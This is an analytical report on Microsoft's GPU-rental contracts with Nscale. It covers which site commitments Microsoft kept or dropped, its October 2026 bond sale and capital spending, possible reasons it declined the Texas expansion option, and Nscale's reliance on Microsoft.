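Delivery is going less well. Dina cites a Bloomberg report that Nscale's flagship Norwegian site was six months late in October, with only 6.4 MW of a planned 30 MW data centre running. The report may refer to Glomfjord, an older Nscale site south of Narvik that Computer Weekly lists at 30 MW. But the 30 MW could also be a first building at Narvik, in which case the delay directly affects Microsoft.

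Most of Microsoft's first Narvik order, worth $6.2 billion, had yet to start at the end of August. Even if all $2.6 billion of Nscale's active contracts were for Narvik, they would cover less than half of that order.

### Sines, Portugal

Sines, in Portugal, was the smallest site in the October 2025 agreement, with about 12,600 chips due from early 2026. Computer Weekly puts the data centre's initial power use at about 20 MW.

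The Portugal contract still stands, as far as anyone has reported. When Microsoft left Loughton, Ingham listed Portugal among the places where the two companies were still working together.

Nscale's revenue suggests that Sines may have started on or close to schedule. The company took in about $37 million in the first quarter of 2026 and a little over $100 million in the second. At the Norwegian price, 12,600 chips would bring in about $1.5 billion over five years, or $75 million a quarter. That is close to the increase of about $67 million between the two quarters, although new business at other sites could also explain the rise.

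Nscale later announced a much bigger second stage at Sines, with more than 66,000 Vera Rubin chips from late 2027. In its article, The Energy Mag mentions this stage directly after Nscale's Microsoft contracts but does not name the customer.

The customer is probably Microsoft, because its known orders are too small to explain the $43.8 billion total in Nscale's filing. At the Norwegian price, the four sites announced in October 2025 come to about $22.8 billion, which leaves $21 billion unexplained. The 30,000 extra chips at Narvik would have to cost $700,000 each to fill that gap, almost six times the price per chip in the first order there. If Microsoft also ordered the 66,000 chips at Sines, the average falls to about $220,000. That is still higher than in the GB300 contracts, but these chips are newer and use more power, and the contract may run longer.

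If so, Microsoft is expanding more in Portugal than in Norway. At the power use per chip estimated for Narvik, 66,000 Rubin chips would need about 240 MW, as much as the whole first phase in Texas.

### Madison, North Carolina

Nscale has not said publicly who will use its 96-acre site at Madison, and it named no customer when it announced its loan for the site in August 2026.

The loan suggests that the site has a customer. At the equipment prices from the IREN contract and The Information, equipping the site's full 40 MW would cost between $1.2 billion and $2 billion, so the loan of up to $1.2 billion could cover 60% to 100% of it. The loan also has an investment-grade rating. Lenders rarely offer so much on such terms unless a financially strong customer has signed a contract or someone else has guaranteed the payments.

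Microsoft would fit that description, and its orders back the Texas loan that Nscale closed on the same day, but it is not the only candidate. Microsoft and Anthropic together account for up to $88.4 billion of Nscale's $103.4 billion of contracts, according to Rijo. That leaves about $15 billion for other customers, and a 40 MW site could easily belong to one of them. Nvidia also backs about $860 million of Nscale's lease obligations, 李 reports, so a strong rating at one of Nscale's sites need not come from the tenant.

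### What Microsoft gave up and what it kept

The table groups the sites by what happened to Microsoft's commitment. For the second phase in Texas, it gives both possible sizes.

| What happened | Site | Capacity | What Microsoft had | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding contract ended | Loughton, England | 50 MW | Contract announced in September 2025 | No announced customer; no grid power until the 2030s |
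| Non-binding plan dropped | Mason County, West Virginia | Up to 1,350 MW | Letter of intent, March 2026 | Anthropic has the first 460 MW |
| Option declined | Texas, second phase | 460 or 700 MW | Option announced in October 2025 | Nscale is talking to other customers |
| Contract kept | Texas, first phase | About 240 MW | Contract announced in October 2025 | In force; not in full service at the end of August |
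| Contract kept, probably enlarged | Sines, Portugal | About 20 MW, perhaps 240 MW more | Contract announced in October 2025 | In force; customer for the second stage not named |
| Contract enlarged | Narvik, Norway | 230 MW | Contracts of September 2025 and April 2026 | More than 30,000 extra chips due in 2027 |
| Unknown | Madison, North Carolina | Up to 40 MW | Nothing announced | Financed; customer not named |

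Microsoft has kept nearly all of its firm orders with Nscale, but Nscale has lost most of the growth it had advertised. Microsoft ended only one firm order, for 50 MW at a site without power. The other 1,800 to 2,050 MW it gave up was capacity it had never committed to rent. Its remaining orders total about 490 MW, or about 730 MW if the second stage at Sines is also for Microsoft.

Microsoft added capacity in Europe, in steps of perhaps 110 and 240 MW, and refused American projects of at least 460 MW. Size and location distinguish the offers it accepted from those it refused better than timing does, since the chips for Narvik are due in 2027 and those for Sines from late 2027, about the same dates as for the capacity it turned down in Texas and West Virginia. However, there are only four decisions to compare, and the one at Sines is inferred from Nscale's accounts.

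## Was the refusal connected to Microsoft's $25 billion bond sale?

The bond sale almost certainly didn't cause the refusal. Microsoft priced the bonds on 29 October 2026, but it had turned down the Texas option by July at the latest, if Reuters' source has the date right. The two events look connected mainly because the refusal became public on 5 November, one day after the bond sale was due to close. Both decisions could still reflect the same caution about long-term commitments.

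### What Microsoft sold

Microsoft borrowed the $25 billion in ten parts, which it must repay between 2028 and 2066. It pays fixed interest of 4.85% to 6.35% a year on $23 billion and a floating rate on the other $2 billion, according to Radar Digital's *Microsoft issues US$ 25 billion in bonds after exit offer* (2026), which cites the company's statement and prospectus. Microsoft had last sold investment-grade bonds in the United States in January 2017, when it raised $17 billion in seven parts (Microsoft, 2017).

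"Investment-grade" means that rating agencies consider a default unlikely. Microsoft and Johnson & Johnson are the only American companies with the top rating, AAA, from both Moody's and S&P.

The table gives the terms of four of the bond sale's ten parts. The first three rows come from *Microsoft Returns to the Bond Market to Fuel Massive Capital Spending Plans* (Atkins, 2026). The spread on the 40-year notes comes from *Storslam för Microsoft* (Söderlund, 2026), an article for the Swedish news site Dagens PS. The interest rate on the 40-year notes is an inference, because 6.35% is the highest rate in the sale and the longest notes normally pay the most.

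| Notes | Yearly interest | Spread over US Treasuries |
|---|---|---|
| 5-year | 5.20% | 0.45 percentage points |
| 10-year | 5.55% | 0.65 percentage points |
| 30-year | 6.25% | 0.95 percentage points |
| 40-year | Probably 6.35% | 1.05 percentage points |

A yield spread is the extra return investors want for lending to a company instead of the US government, whose Treasury bonds they treat as the safest dollar investment. When Microsoft priced its ten-year notes, ten-year Treasuries yielded about 4.9%, and investors asked for another 0.65 percentage points, for a total of 5.55%. Microsoft therefore pays $55.5 million a year on every $1 billion of these notes, only about $6.5 million more than the US government would have paid.

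In 2017 the spread on Microsoft's ten-year notes was wider, at 0.85 percentage points, but the interest rate was only 3.3% because Treasury yields were about half what they are now. Microsoft's borrowing costs have risen because interest rates have risen for everyone, not because investors trust the company less. The $4 billion of notes from 2017 fall due in February 2027. Replacing them with new ten-year notes at 5.55% would cost Microsoft about $90 million more a year in interest.

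Investors placed orders for $115 billion, more than four times what Microsoft was selling, according to Söderlund, who cites Bloomberg. Order totals like this exaggerate demand somewhat, because investors who expect to receive only part of their order tend to ask for more than they want. The banks had first suggested a spread of up to 1.35 percentage points for the 40-year notes, the Chinese financial news service 智通财经 reported in *微软(MSFT.US)时隔9年重返美国投资级债市 拟筹250亿美元加码AI投资* (2026). Demand was still strong enough for them to cut the spreads by up to 0.30 percentage points. A cut of that size on the whole $25 billion would save Microsoft $75 million a year.

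The total interest depends on how Microsoft divided the money among the ten parts. The whole issue would cost $1.2 billion a year at the lowest fixed rate and $1.6 billion at the highest. The actual figure is probably near the middle, about $1.4 billion. Microsoft made an operating profit of $45.9 billion in the September quarter, according to its results announcement, *FY27 Q1*. At that rate, it earns a year's interest on the bonds in about three days.

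Microsoft has not reserved the bond money for AI. Radar Digital lists capital expenditure, day-to-day operations, acquisitions, share buybacks and repayment of older debt as permitted uses. This wording is standard and gives little idea of how a company plans to spend the money. Microsoft also gave general purposes for its 2017 bond sale, although Atkins connects that sale with the company's purchase of LinkedIn.

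### How much Microsoft is spending

Articles about the bond sale disagree on Microsoft's capital expenditure for the latest quarter. Radar Digital gives $45.2 billion, while Atkins gives more than $50 billion and adds that Microsoft expects about $170 billion for the fiscal year. According to Microsoft's *Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), finance chief Amy Hood gave all three numbers on the 28 October results call, but for different periods.

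| Measure | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Capital expenditure, including $7.4 billion of finance leases | July to September 2026 | $45.2 billion |
| Cash paid for property and equipment | July to September 2026 | $39.4 billion |
| Capital expenditure, forecast | October to December 2026 | Over $50 billion |
| Capital expenditure, forecast | Calendar year 2026 | About $170 billion |

The correct figure for the latest quarter is $45.2 billion. Microsoft will probably spend more than $190 billion in fiscal 2027, which runs from July 2026 to June 2027, because spending in the first half comes to at least $95 billion and Hood expects it to accelerate in the second.

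The first two rows differ mainly because of finance leases. A finance lease is a long rental that accounting rules treat much like a purchase on credit. Microsoft counts the full value as capital expenditure on the day the lease starts, though it pays the money over years. (The gap isn't exactly $7.4 billion, since Microsoft doesn't always pay for equipment in the quarter in which it receives it.)

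Hood linked the quarter's total to other companies' delays in delivering capacity that Microsoft had expected by September, so at least some of the capacity that Microsoft rents must count as capital expenditure. If the optional second phase in Texas had included a finance lease, it could have added billions of dollars to Microsoft's reported spending as each batch started, long before Microsoft had paid most of the rent.

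Some GPU rental contracts that Hood had expected to help in the December quarter have also slipped to the first half of 2027. She did not name the late suppliers. Nscale may be one of them, given its reported delays in Norway, but Microsoft rents from several neoclouds.

### Why Microsoft wanted outside money

Microsoft's business was growing quickly when it sold the bonds. Revenue rose 19% from a year earlier, to $92.3 billion, and Azure's revenue rose 48%. Microsoft had $677 billion in signed contracts that it had not yet delivered on, up 73%, and Hood said that demand still exceeded supply.

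Spending was growing faster still. Cash from operations rose 29% to $58 billion, but the cash that Microsoft paid for property and equipment doubled. Free cash flow was therefore $18.6 billion, down from about $25.7 billion a year earlier, going by the figures in 智通财经. (Microsoft calculates free cash flow from the $39.4 billion that it paid in cash, not from the $45.2 billion.)

On the call, Hood said Microsoft would seek other funding "to complement cash generated by the business and preserve financial flexibility" when the terms were attractive. An analyst asked whether that meant debt or equity. Hood replied that Microsoft already used leases and could borrow easily because of its credit ratings. She said the company had not yet raised money in the debt markets; it was selling bonds the next day.

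Hood also expects free cash flow to stay positive for the whole fiscal year, so Microsoft could have covered its investment without the bonds. The company returned $10.2 billion to shareholders in the September quarter through dividends and share buybacks, which a company short of cash would normally cut first. Brett Kozlowski, a fund manager at GW&K Investment Management whom Söderlund quotes, called the timing "opportunistic". That seems right, because Microsoft had just reported strong results and investors had few other chances to buy long-dated AAA bonds paying more than 6%.

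### How much the other hyperscalers have borrowed

From January through October 2026, Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta, Microsoft and Oracle sold $182 billion of bonds in the United States. They sold $93.3 billion in 2025 and less than $17 billion in 2024, according to Atkins. Microsoft's $25 billion is about a seventh of the 2026 total, and the other four companies sold an average of about $39 billion each.

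Amazon made the largest of these sales, $37 billion on 10 March, and borrowed another €14.5 billion in Europe the same week. Alphabet sold $25 billion on 6 August. Including data centre developers, the total for 2026 is more than $313 billion, almost three times the figure for all of 2025, according to InternetUA's *Microsoft уперше за дев'ять років виходить на ринок облігацій* (2026), a Ukrainian article based on Bloomberg's reporting.

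Microsoft was therefore late to join in, and it needed the money less than its rivals. Alphabet spent $9.07 billion more than it took in during the third quarter, and Meta had just reported its first negative free cash flow in more than a decade, according to Azhar's Reuters story *Microsoft expects to raise $25 billion in US bond sale, source says* (2026).

Investors consider some of these borrowers riskier than others. InternetUA reports that insuring Meta's debt against default costs 1.16% of the insured amount per year, compared with about 2.75% for Oracle's. A shortage of credit would therefore be a more plausible reason for Oracle to turn down a large rental contract than it is for Microsoft.

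### Could Microsoft have been saving money for the bonds, or because of them?

Microsoft could have planned its borrowing well before October, so the gap of three months or more does not by itself rule out a connection. But however close together the two decisions were, the sums involved make a shortage of money an unlikely reason for the refusal.

At late 2025 prices, the second phase in Texas would have cost Microsoft between $22 billion and $41 billion, depending on its size. Over five years, the length of Microsoft's contract with IREN, that would be about $4 billion to $8 billion a year, or 3% to 5% of what Microsoft expects to invest in 2026. Microsoft would have owed most of the money only after the service began in late 2027.

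Nscale might have asked for some of the money earlier. If Microsoft had paid 20% in advance, as it does with IREN, the prepayments would have totaled between $4 billion and $8 billion. Microsoft's quarterly filing (2026) reports $78.3 billion in cash and short-term investments on 31 March 2026, around when the company was probably deciding about Texas. Even $8 billion would have been only about a tenth of that.

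Those reserves had fallen by $16 billion in nine months, which is some evidence that Microsoft had reason to watch its commitments more closely. But it could still have borrowed, since Amazon raised its $37 billion that same month with a lower credit rating than Microsoft's. When Microsoft did sell bonds in October, investors ordered $90 billion more than it sold. That excess was over twice the highest estimate for the whole second phase at 2025 prices.

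Refusing the option would also have done little to improve the results that Microsoft showed to bond investors. The second phase was due to start in late 2027, after the end of the fiscal year covered by Hood's outlook. Unless Microsoft prepaid, signing the contract would not have changed its capital expenditure for the September quarter, its forecast for calendar 2026 or its expectation of positive free cash flow. It would have added $22 billion to $41 billion to Microsoft's future rental commitments, a modest amount for a company with an operating profit of about $46 billion a quarter.

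### A shared policy is possible

Microsoft may have been trying in 2026 to avoid long commitments to particular sites and suppliers. That would explain why it declined the Texas option and would fit Hood's wish to preserve financial flexibility.

A take-or-pay contract resembles debt, and rating agencies generally count long leases as borrowing. The second phase could have committed Microsoft to paying about as much as the whole bond issue raised, or more. But Microsoft can use the bond money to buy chips, build data centres, rent from another neocloud or repay old debt, whereas the Texas contract would have bought computing from one young supplier at one site. A finance chief who wanted flexibility could sensibly issue the bonds and refuse the contract.

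Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, expressed a similar preference on the October call, saying he wanted many business customers rather than "four customers who buy a lot of capacity from you". He said Microsoft would sell to large buyers if the price was right and would otherwise be patient. A company with that approach has less reason to reserve hundreds of megawatts at a time for a single AI developer. But Nadella was speaking months after the reported refusal, and he was discussing Microsoft's sales rather than its suppliers.

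Microsoft was also looking to cut staff costs. Three days before it priced the bonds, it offered voluntary redundancy to about 60,000 of its 223,000 employees. Radar Digital notes that the company did not present either announcement as the cause of the other.

If Microsoft had a policy of limiting commitments, it applied the policy selectively. The company opened 24 data centres in the September quarter and expects to spend more in 2027. It also took the extra chips at Narvik in April 2026, probably within a few months of declining the Texas option. Those decisions would be consistent with a stricter test for each new site, but not with a general cut in spending.

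Neither Hood nor Nadella mentioned Nscale on the call, and Azhar's story on the bond sale doesn't mention it either. This is only weak evidence against a connection, because the refusal was not yet public. The strongest support for a single policy behind both the refusal and the bond sale is the summer review of data centres that, according to Capelouto, led Microsoft to leave the West Virginia talks. But Microsoft may already have declined the Texas option by then, and Capelouto's source did not connect the review with the bonds.

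## Why might Microsoft have said no?

Microsoft has not publicly said why it declined the Texas option. Reuters gave no reason in its first report, and the summaries of its follow-up story don't include one either. Any explanation is therefore an inference from Microsoft's other deals and what its executives have told investors.

The closest thing to a reported reason comes from talks about a different site, in West Virginia. Capelouto's source said Microsoft left those talks during a review of its data centres and how much power they generate on site. The same review could have covered Texas if Microsoft was still deciding by the summer. The question of on-site power may not apply to Texas, though, because Nscale never said whether the second phase would use the grid or its own generators.

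The Democratic victory in the election for governor of Texas almost certainly did not cause the refusal, although Sputnik's *Microsoft Scraps Plans to Expand Texas Data Center Project* (2026) linked the two. If Reuters' source has the date right, Microsoft decided at least three months before Texans voted on 3 November.

Microsoft probably decided against the larger deal in the first half of 2026, so later events can't have caused the refusal, though they can be evidence of a lasting policy.

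### Building, leasing and renting

Microsoft may prefer its own data centres, and it is expanding fast. Nadella said on the July 2026 results call that the company had added 88 data centres in a year, 31 of them in the latest quarter (Microsoft, 2026). It added about 1 GW of capacity in that quarter and another 1 GW in the quarter before, as Microsoft had reported in April. At that pace, Microsoft would add as much capacity as the second phase in Texas in six to nine weeks.

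But Nadella didn't separate the buildings Microsoft owns from those it leases, and the company is leasing more than ever. On 30 June 2026 it had $329.1 billion of leases that had not yet started, mostly for data centres, up from $92.7 billion a year earlier, according to BTW Media's summary of the annual filing. These leases start between fiscal 2027 and fiscal 2033 and last from one to 20 years. Some still depend on conditions that landlords or projects must meet, so Microsoft may never owe the full amount.

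An accounting change will make some of this leasing less visible. In July, Microsoft extended the estimated life of its data centres from 15 to 25 years. Accountants usually class a lease as a finance lease if it covers about three quarters or more of the asset's life. A 15-year lease covers all of a 15-year life but only 60% of a 25-year one, so it can become an operating lease, which Microsoft leaves out of capital expenditure. The change cut its 2026 capital expenditure forecast from about $190 billion to about $175 billion, although Microsoft said its investment plans were otherwise unchanged.

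Microsoft may be willing to lease buildings but prefer to buy the chips itself. That would fit its many leases better than a general reluctance to use other companies' buildings. Hood said in July that roughly two thirds of the quarter's capital expenditure went on short-lived equipment, mainly processors. If demand weakens, she said, "you just slow down" those purchases. A customer that leases an empty building can delay filling it, but a take-or-pay contract for running GPUs removes that choice because the supplier has already bought the chips.

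Microsoft's spending plans in late 2025 are also consistent with this account. In October, Hood said the company would spend more on both processors and data centre leases that fiscal year (Directions on Microsoft, 2025).

Still, Microsoft signed several contracts for complete GPU services at about the same time:

| Supplier | Date | Published size |
|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | General agreement in February 2023 | Payments of $1.2 billion in 2024 |
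| Nebius | September 2025 | $17.4 billion through 2031, or up to $19.4 billion with extra capacity |
| IREN | November 2025 | About $9.7 billion over five years |
| Lambda | November 2025 | "Multibillion-dollar", for tens of thousands of GPUs |
| Nscale | Orders from September 2025 to April 2026 | Up to $43.8 billion, through December 2033 |

Microsoft was clearly willing to rent chips when it was short of capacity. Nearly all the contracts in the table date from a period of about eight months, and most of the capacity with a published date was due in 2026 or 2027. The contracts look like a way to get through a shortage while Microsoft's own projects caught up. The second phase in Texas was due to start in late 2027, when a stopgap would have been less useful.

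Nscale's contracts are also more than twice as large as those of Nebius, the next-largest supplier with a published total. The second phase would have added $22 billion to $41 billion, bringing Nscale's total to between $66 billion and $85 billion. Microsoft might have turned it down just to avoid relying so heavily on one young company.

### What renting costs compared with building

Microsoft can borrow more cheaply than any neocloud, which gives it a reason to buy equipment itself. Suppose a data centre needs $10 billion of GPUs and related equipment, enough to fill about 345 MW at the price IREN agreed with Dell. The table shows the yearly interest if the buyer borrows the whole sum and repays none of it for five years.

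| Borrower | Interest rate | Interest per year | Over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, ten-year notes of October 2026 | 5.55% | $555 million | $2.8 billion |
| Neocloud with a loan backed by a strong customer | 7% (assumed) | $700 million | $3.5 billion |
| CoreWeave, unsecured notes of July 2025 | 9% | $900 million | $4.5 billion |

CoreWeave's notes are a rough guide to what a neocloud pays to borrow on its own credit. Nscale should pay less on its Texas loan, which has an investment-grade rating, but it could not borrow the whole $10 billion that way. Shareholders who provide the rest will expect a higher return than lenders do.

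At CoreWeave's rate, the neocloud pays $345 million a year more in interest than Microsoft would. Microsoft is paying IREN $9.7 billion for a service that needs $5.8 billion of equipment. At that ratio, $10 billion of equipment would bring in about $16.7 billion in rent over five years, or $3.3 billion a year, so the extra interest is about a tenth of the rent.

The rent also has to cover the supplier's profit. If Microsoft bought the same equipment, it would pay $10 billion plus $2.8 billion in interest, which is $3.9 billion less than the rent. It would have to pay for the building, staff and electricity for five years out of that $3.9 billion. Electricity would cost about $750 million at an assumed $50 per megawatt-hour. Buying would probably be cheaper, especially since Microsoft would own the chips at the end, but the saving depends heavily on what the building costs.

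The chips might not be worth much after five years. With a rental contract, the supplier is left with the old equipment, and Microsoft can move to something newer. But the contract protects Microsoft much less during the five years. If better chips make the old ones cheap to rent in the third year, Microsoft still has to pay the agreed price.

The main advantage of renting is speed. Microsoft had more demand than it could serve in 2025 and 2026, so capacity that arrived a year early could earn a year's extra revenue, which could easily be worth more than $345 million in interest. But if Microsoft decided about Texas in the first half of 2026, it had roughly 18 months or more before the second phase was due. A new data centre takes 24 to 36 months, so Microsoft couldn't have built one from scratch by then, but it could have added capacity in time at sites already under construction.

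Microsoft could already borrow more cheaply than its suppliers when it signed with Nebius and IREN, so the cost of borrowing can't by itself explain why it accepted those contracts and refused this one. But by 2026, the amount of other capacity Microsoft had coming had changed.

### Enough capacity for late 2027

The leases suggest that Microsoft had a lot of computing capacity on the way. If it spent all $329.1 billion on full GPU services at IREN's price, it would get about 6.7 GW, almost ten times the larger version of the second phase. The real capacity is probably higher, because most of the leases are for data centres, which cost much less per megawatt without chips. However, some neocloud contracts may count as leases, so the total may overlap with the contracts above. It also covers projects that don't start until 2033.

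Microsoft has not published how much of this capacity starts each year, so it could have plenty for 2030 but too little for 2027.

Microsoft's executives have consistently described a shortage of computing capacity. Hood said in July 2026 that demand exceeded supply, and she repeated this in October. This is the best argument against the idea that Microsoft had enough capacity. However, she was describing the present, and the Texas decision was about late 2027 and beyond. A company can turn customers away now and still think it has ordered enough for next year, particularly if it expects to double its capacity in two years.

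The length of the commitment also matters. By the end of June, Microsoft's customers had signed contracts worth $678 billion, with a value-weighted average of 2.3 years remaining. A five-year rental starting in late 2027 would run until late 2032. Microsoft would have been relying on renewals or new customers for much of that time.

Nadella seems to have been thinking about this risk. When an analyst asked in July how Microsoft would cope with an oversupply of data centres, Nadella said everyone in the industry was reading about 1873, the year a railway boom ended in a financial panic. He remained optimistic about long-term demand but expected "ups and downs" along the way.

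Microsoft's other deals with Nscale weaken this explanation. It took more than 30,000 extra chips at Narvik for 2027, and it is probably the customer for a large second stage at Sines from late 2027. So it still wanted some capacity for that period. It may have needed that capacity in Europe but had enough in the United States, where it could choose among many more sites.

### Doubts about Nscale

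When Microsoft was deciding about the second phase, Nscale had not yet delivered the first. An order for two to three times as much at the same campus would have been a large bet on a company about two years old.

Nscale was also having trouble in Norway. In the headline of an earlier story, ServerNews blamed a six-month delay at Glomfjord on a fire, leaks in the cooling system and "more serious problems". This is probably the delay Bloomberg reported in October. If so, the late site was Glomfjord and not Narvik, where Microsoft is the customer. But cooling leaks would still worry any customer waiting for liquid-cooled chips in Texas. If the site was six months late by October, the original date was around April, so Microsoft could have heard about the problems before it decided.

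Microsoft has reportedly pulled back from another AI computing supplier, CoreWeave, before. The Financial Times reported in March 2025 that Microsoft had dropped some commitments with CoreWeave over missed deadlines, although CoreWeave denied that any customer had walked away. Microsoft also reportedly declined an option for more CoreWeave capacity.

Supplier delays later became a visible problem for Microsoft. Its capital expenditure in the September 2026 quarter was at least $4.8 billion below its forecast, based on figures in *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B* (Bishop, 2026), and Hood linked the quarter's total to capacity that other companies had not delivered on time. Azure's revenue was still $33.17 billion, about $850 million more than analysts had forecast, according to *Microsoft's stock rises on solid earnings and revenue beat* (Wheatley, 2026). Hood's comments came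 months after the reported refusal, so they show only that Microsoft had reason to care about delivery.

The expansion at Narvik is hard to reconcile with serious doubts about Nscale. Microsoft signed its last known orders with the company in April 2026, possibly within weeks of declining the Texas option. Because Microsoft committed money to them, those orders are better evidence than the praise of Jon Tinter, Microsoft's head of business development, who called Nscale "an ideal partner" in October 2025, as Intelligent Data Centres reported. He was speaking in a joint announcement, where companies rarely criticise their suppliers.

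Late delivery might not have cost Microsoft much money either. If Nscale's contract is like Nebius's, Microsoft could have cancelled any batch that came too late. It would have lost time, and perhaps some customers, but it wouldn't have had to pay for chips it never received. So even if Microsoft was cautious, it could have exercised the option and kept the right to cancel. It would have had less protection if it had paid in advance, as it does with IREN, and Nscale had then run out of money.

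### Better prices, places or chips

Microsoft might have found a better offer, though rising prices for computing make this less likely. In July 2026, Hood cited prices in the spot market, where customers buy without long contracts, as a sign of how scarce computing was. A month later, Anthropic agreed to pay almost twice as much per megawatt in West Virginia as Microsoft was probably paying in Texas, though the two contracts are not strictly comparable.

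If the option fixed a price in October 2025, rising prices should have made Microsoft more likely to use it. So either the option left the price open, or Microsoft thought it could provide the same computing for less, or price wasn't the deciding factor. The terms are secret, so there is no way to tell which explanation is right.

Microsoft's own chips are some evidence that it could do better. According to Nadella, its Maia 200 chip delivers 30% better performance per dollar than the newest other hardware in its data centres, so the same work would cost 23% less. Across the whole second phase, that would save $5 billion to $9 billion. This estimate is generous because Nadella was comparing hardware, not rental contracts, and Microsoft can't move every customer's work from Nvidia's chips to Maia.

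Wanting newer Nvidia chips is a weaker reason. The first phase was planned around GB300 chips, but Nscale is due to supply Microsoft with Vera Rubin chips at Narvik in 2027, so it would have been unlikely to fill a new Texas building with older chips late that year. Unless the option required a particular chip, Microsoft didn't have to refuse it to get the latest ones.

There is more evidence that Microsoft preferred certain locations. Tinter said in a statement about the Narvik expansion, quoted by Parameter, that demand was growing "across Europe". Data centres there can serve European customers who want their data kept nearby. Nscale's Texas campus had no such advantage over other American sites where Microsoft could build or lease.

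### Less dependence on a few AI laboratories

Nadella has said for more than a year that he doesn't want to build Azure around a few very large customers. On 29 October 2025, two weeks after Nscale announced the Texas option, he told analysts that Microsoft had been turning down business that was too concentrated. CRN Asia's *Microsoft Q1 earnings* quotes him as saying that each time it did, "the day after, I feel better". A year later, he ended a remark about relying on four large customers with "that's not a business" (Millward, 2026, *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*).

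These statements come from before and after the refusal, so the same policy was probably in force when Microsoft decided. Microsoft's accounts help to explain the policy. The value of its signed customer contracts grew by 84% in the year to June 2026, but by only 25% without OpenAI. A large part of Microsoft's future revenue therefore depends on OpenAI, which by April 2026 had cut its infrastructure plans from $1.4 trillion to $600 billion by 2030, as The Decoder reported.

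Hood said in July that nearly 90% of Microsoft's cloud revenue in the past year came from customers other than the companies that develop the most advanced models. She added that these other customers also accounted for all the growth in signed contracts since the previous quarter. If Microsoft expects more of its growth to come from ordinary businesses, it needs capacity that it can spread over many regions and add in small steps. Several hundred megawatts at one site in West Texas would suit an AI laboratory better.

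But nobody has reported which customers the second phase was for. Microsoft could have used it for Copilot, its AI assistant, or for thousands of smaller Azure customers. It also took the extra capacity at Narvik knowing that OpenAI was interested in renting some of it. Nadella's policy evidently still allowed Microsoft to serve large laboratories at the right price.

### Ranking the explanations

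The best-supported explanation is that Microsoft had arranged enough American capacity for late 2027 and after, on terms that left it freer to change its plans. The much larger lease total and the gigawatt added each quarter show that it had alternatives. The reported review of its data centres shows that it was reconsidering such projects around the time it refused the deal. The continuing shortage is a real objection, but it applies more to 2026 than to the years the option covered.

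The next possible explanation is that Nadella wanted Microsoft to depend less on a few AI laboratories. He said so publicly and repeatedly, but nothing ties this to the Texas site. It would also reinforce the first explanation, because a company that expects fewer giant customers needs fewer giant sites.

Microsoft may have had doubts about Nscale, especially about giving so much business to one supplier that had not yet finished the first phase. This is plausible, but the Narvik orders make it less likely. A general preference for owning data centres has less support, because Microsoft also leases them. A preference for leasing buildings and buying its own chips is more convincing, but it doesn't explain why Microsoft kept renting chips from Nscale in Norway.

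The explanation that Microsoft hoped for a better price has the least support, since the market was rising and the option's price is unknown. Both this explanation and the one based on doubts about Nscale are guesses. Even the top-ranked explanation is only a reasonable inference, and learning a single contract term, such as a high fixed price or an early deadline, could change the ranking.

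## How much does Nscale depend on Microsoft, and what does the refusal cost it?

Microsoft accounts for about 42% of the business that Nscale has signed. That share would rise to about three quarters if Nscale lost its contract with Anthropic, which it has not yet financed. The Texas refusal did not reduce Microsoft's signed orders, but it deprived Nscale of the best tenant it could have had for its next stage of growth. It also spared Nscale from having to raise many more billions when it was already short of money.

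### Who makes up the $103.4 billion

Nscale published its contract totals in its Form S-1, the registration document a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before selling shares to the public. The figures are as of 31 August 2026 and show total contract value, the amount customers would pay over the full terms of their contracts if Nscale delivered all the capacity.

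| Customer | Contract value | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Up to $44.6 billion | 43% |
| Microsoft | Up to $43.8 billion | 42% |
| All others | About $15 billion | 15% |
| Total | $103.4 billion | 100% |

Only $2.6 billion of this, or 2.5%, was active at the end of August.

A month earlier, Nscale had depended on Microsoft far more. The Energy Mag reported that in early August Nscale was showing investors a total of about $51 billion. Microsoft's last known orders date from April, so the total presumably included all $43.8 billion of them, or about 86%. Anthropic's contract accounts for most of the increase since then, and other customers added perhaps $8 billion. Microsoft helped reduce Nscale's dependence on it by leaving the West Virginia talks.

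If the Anthropic contract does not go ahead, Nscale's total would fall to $58.8 billion, and Microsoft would account for 74% of it.

Nscale almost certainly left the second phase of the Texas project out of the totals in its filing. EconoTimes' *Nscale Filing Puts $103.4 Billion in Active and Contracted TCV* (2026) gives 1,370 MW of active and contracted capacity. Anthropic's building and Microsoft's confirmed orders outside Britain come to about 950 MW. Adding even the smaller version of the second phase would bring that to 1,410 MW, which exceeds the total without any other customers.

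The remaining 420 MW is also consistent with the sites described earlier. The second stage at Sines would use about 240 MW, Loughton 50 MW and Madison 40 MW, which leaves about 90 MW for smaller sites and customers. This makes it more likely that a customer has signed for the second stage at Sines, though that customer may not be Microsoft.

### What customers have paid so far

Nscale had revenue of $19.1 million in 2024 and $33 million in 2025, according to Rijo. In the first half of 2026 it took in $140.6 million, more than 13 times as much as in the first half of 2025.

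Microsoft probably contributed little to Nscale's revenue before 2026, because Sines, the first site due to serve it, was not scheduled to start until then. Its share has probably grown quickly since. If Sines explains the whole rise in revenue between the first and second quarters, Microsoft paid about $67 million, nearly half of Nscale's revenue for the half-year. Anthropic probably paid nothing, since the building it is renting in West Virginia has not been built yet.

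Nscale's contracts run for an average of 5.7 years, so the $103 billion works out at about $18 billion a year. Over the same average term, the $2.6 billion of active contracts comes to about $456 million a year. Nscale's second-quarter revenue was running at about $414 million a year, so the estimate for active contracts looks realistic.

The full total is much harder to judge. Nscale's revenue would have to grow about 44-fold from its second-quarter pace to reach $18 billion a year. The Energy Mag calls the numbers illustrative and notes that when Nscale was showing them to investors, it had not publicly disclosed how much of the total depended on construction milestones or other conditions.

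### Losses, debt and Nvidia's support

In the first half of 2026, Nscale's revenue did not cover the direct cost of its services. Those costs were $189.6 million before depreciation (the wear and ageing of its equipment), or $1.35 for every dollar of revenue. A year earlier, when Nscale was much smaller, its revenue covered them. The ratio should improve as new capacity comes into service, because a company opening data centres has to pay for sites and staff before customers start paying.

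The net loss for the half-year was far larger, at $1.02 billion. Direct costs and $51.3 million of spending on product and technology together exceeded revenue by only about $100 million. The other $920 million must come from items such as depreciation, overheads and interest, and perhaps from non-cash accounting charges. The net loss may therefore overstate how quickly Nscale is spending cash.

Debt is a more immediate burden. Dina reports that Nscale owes $5.5 billion. At an assumed rate of 7%, interest would cost $385 million a year, almost as much as Nscale's annual revenue at its second-quarter pace.

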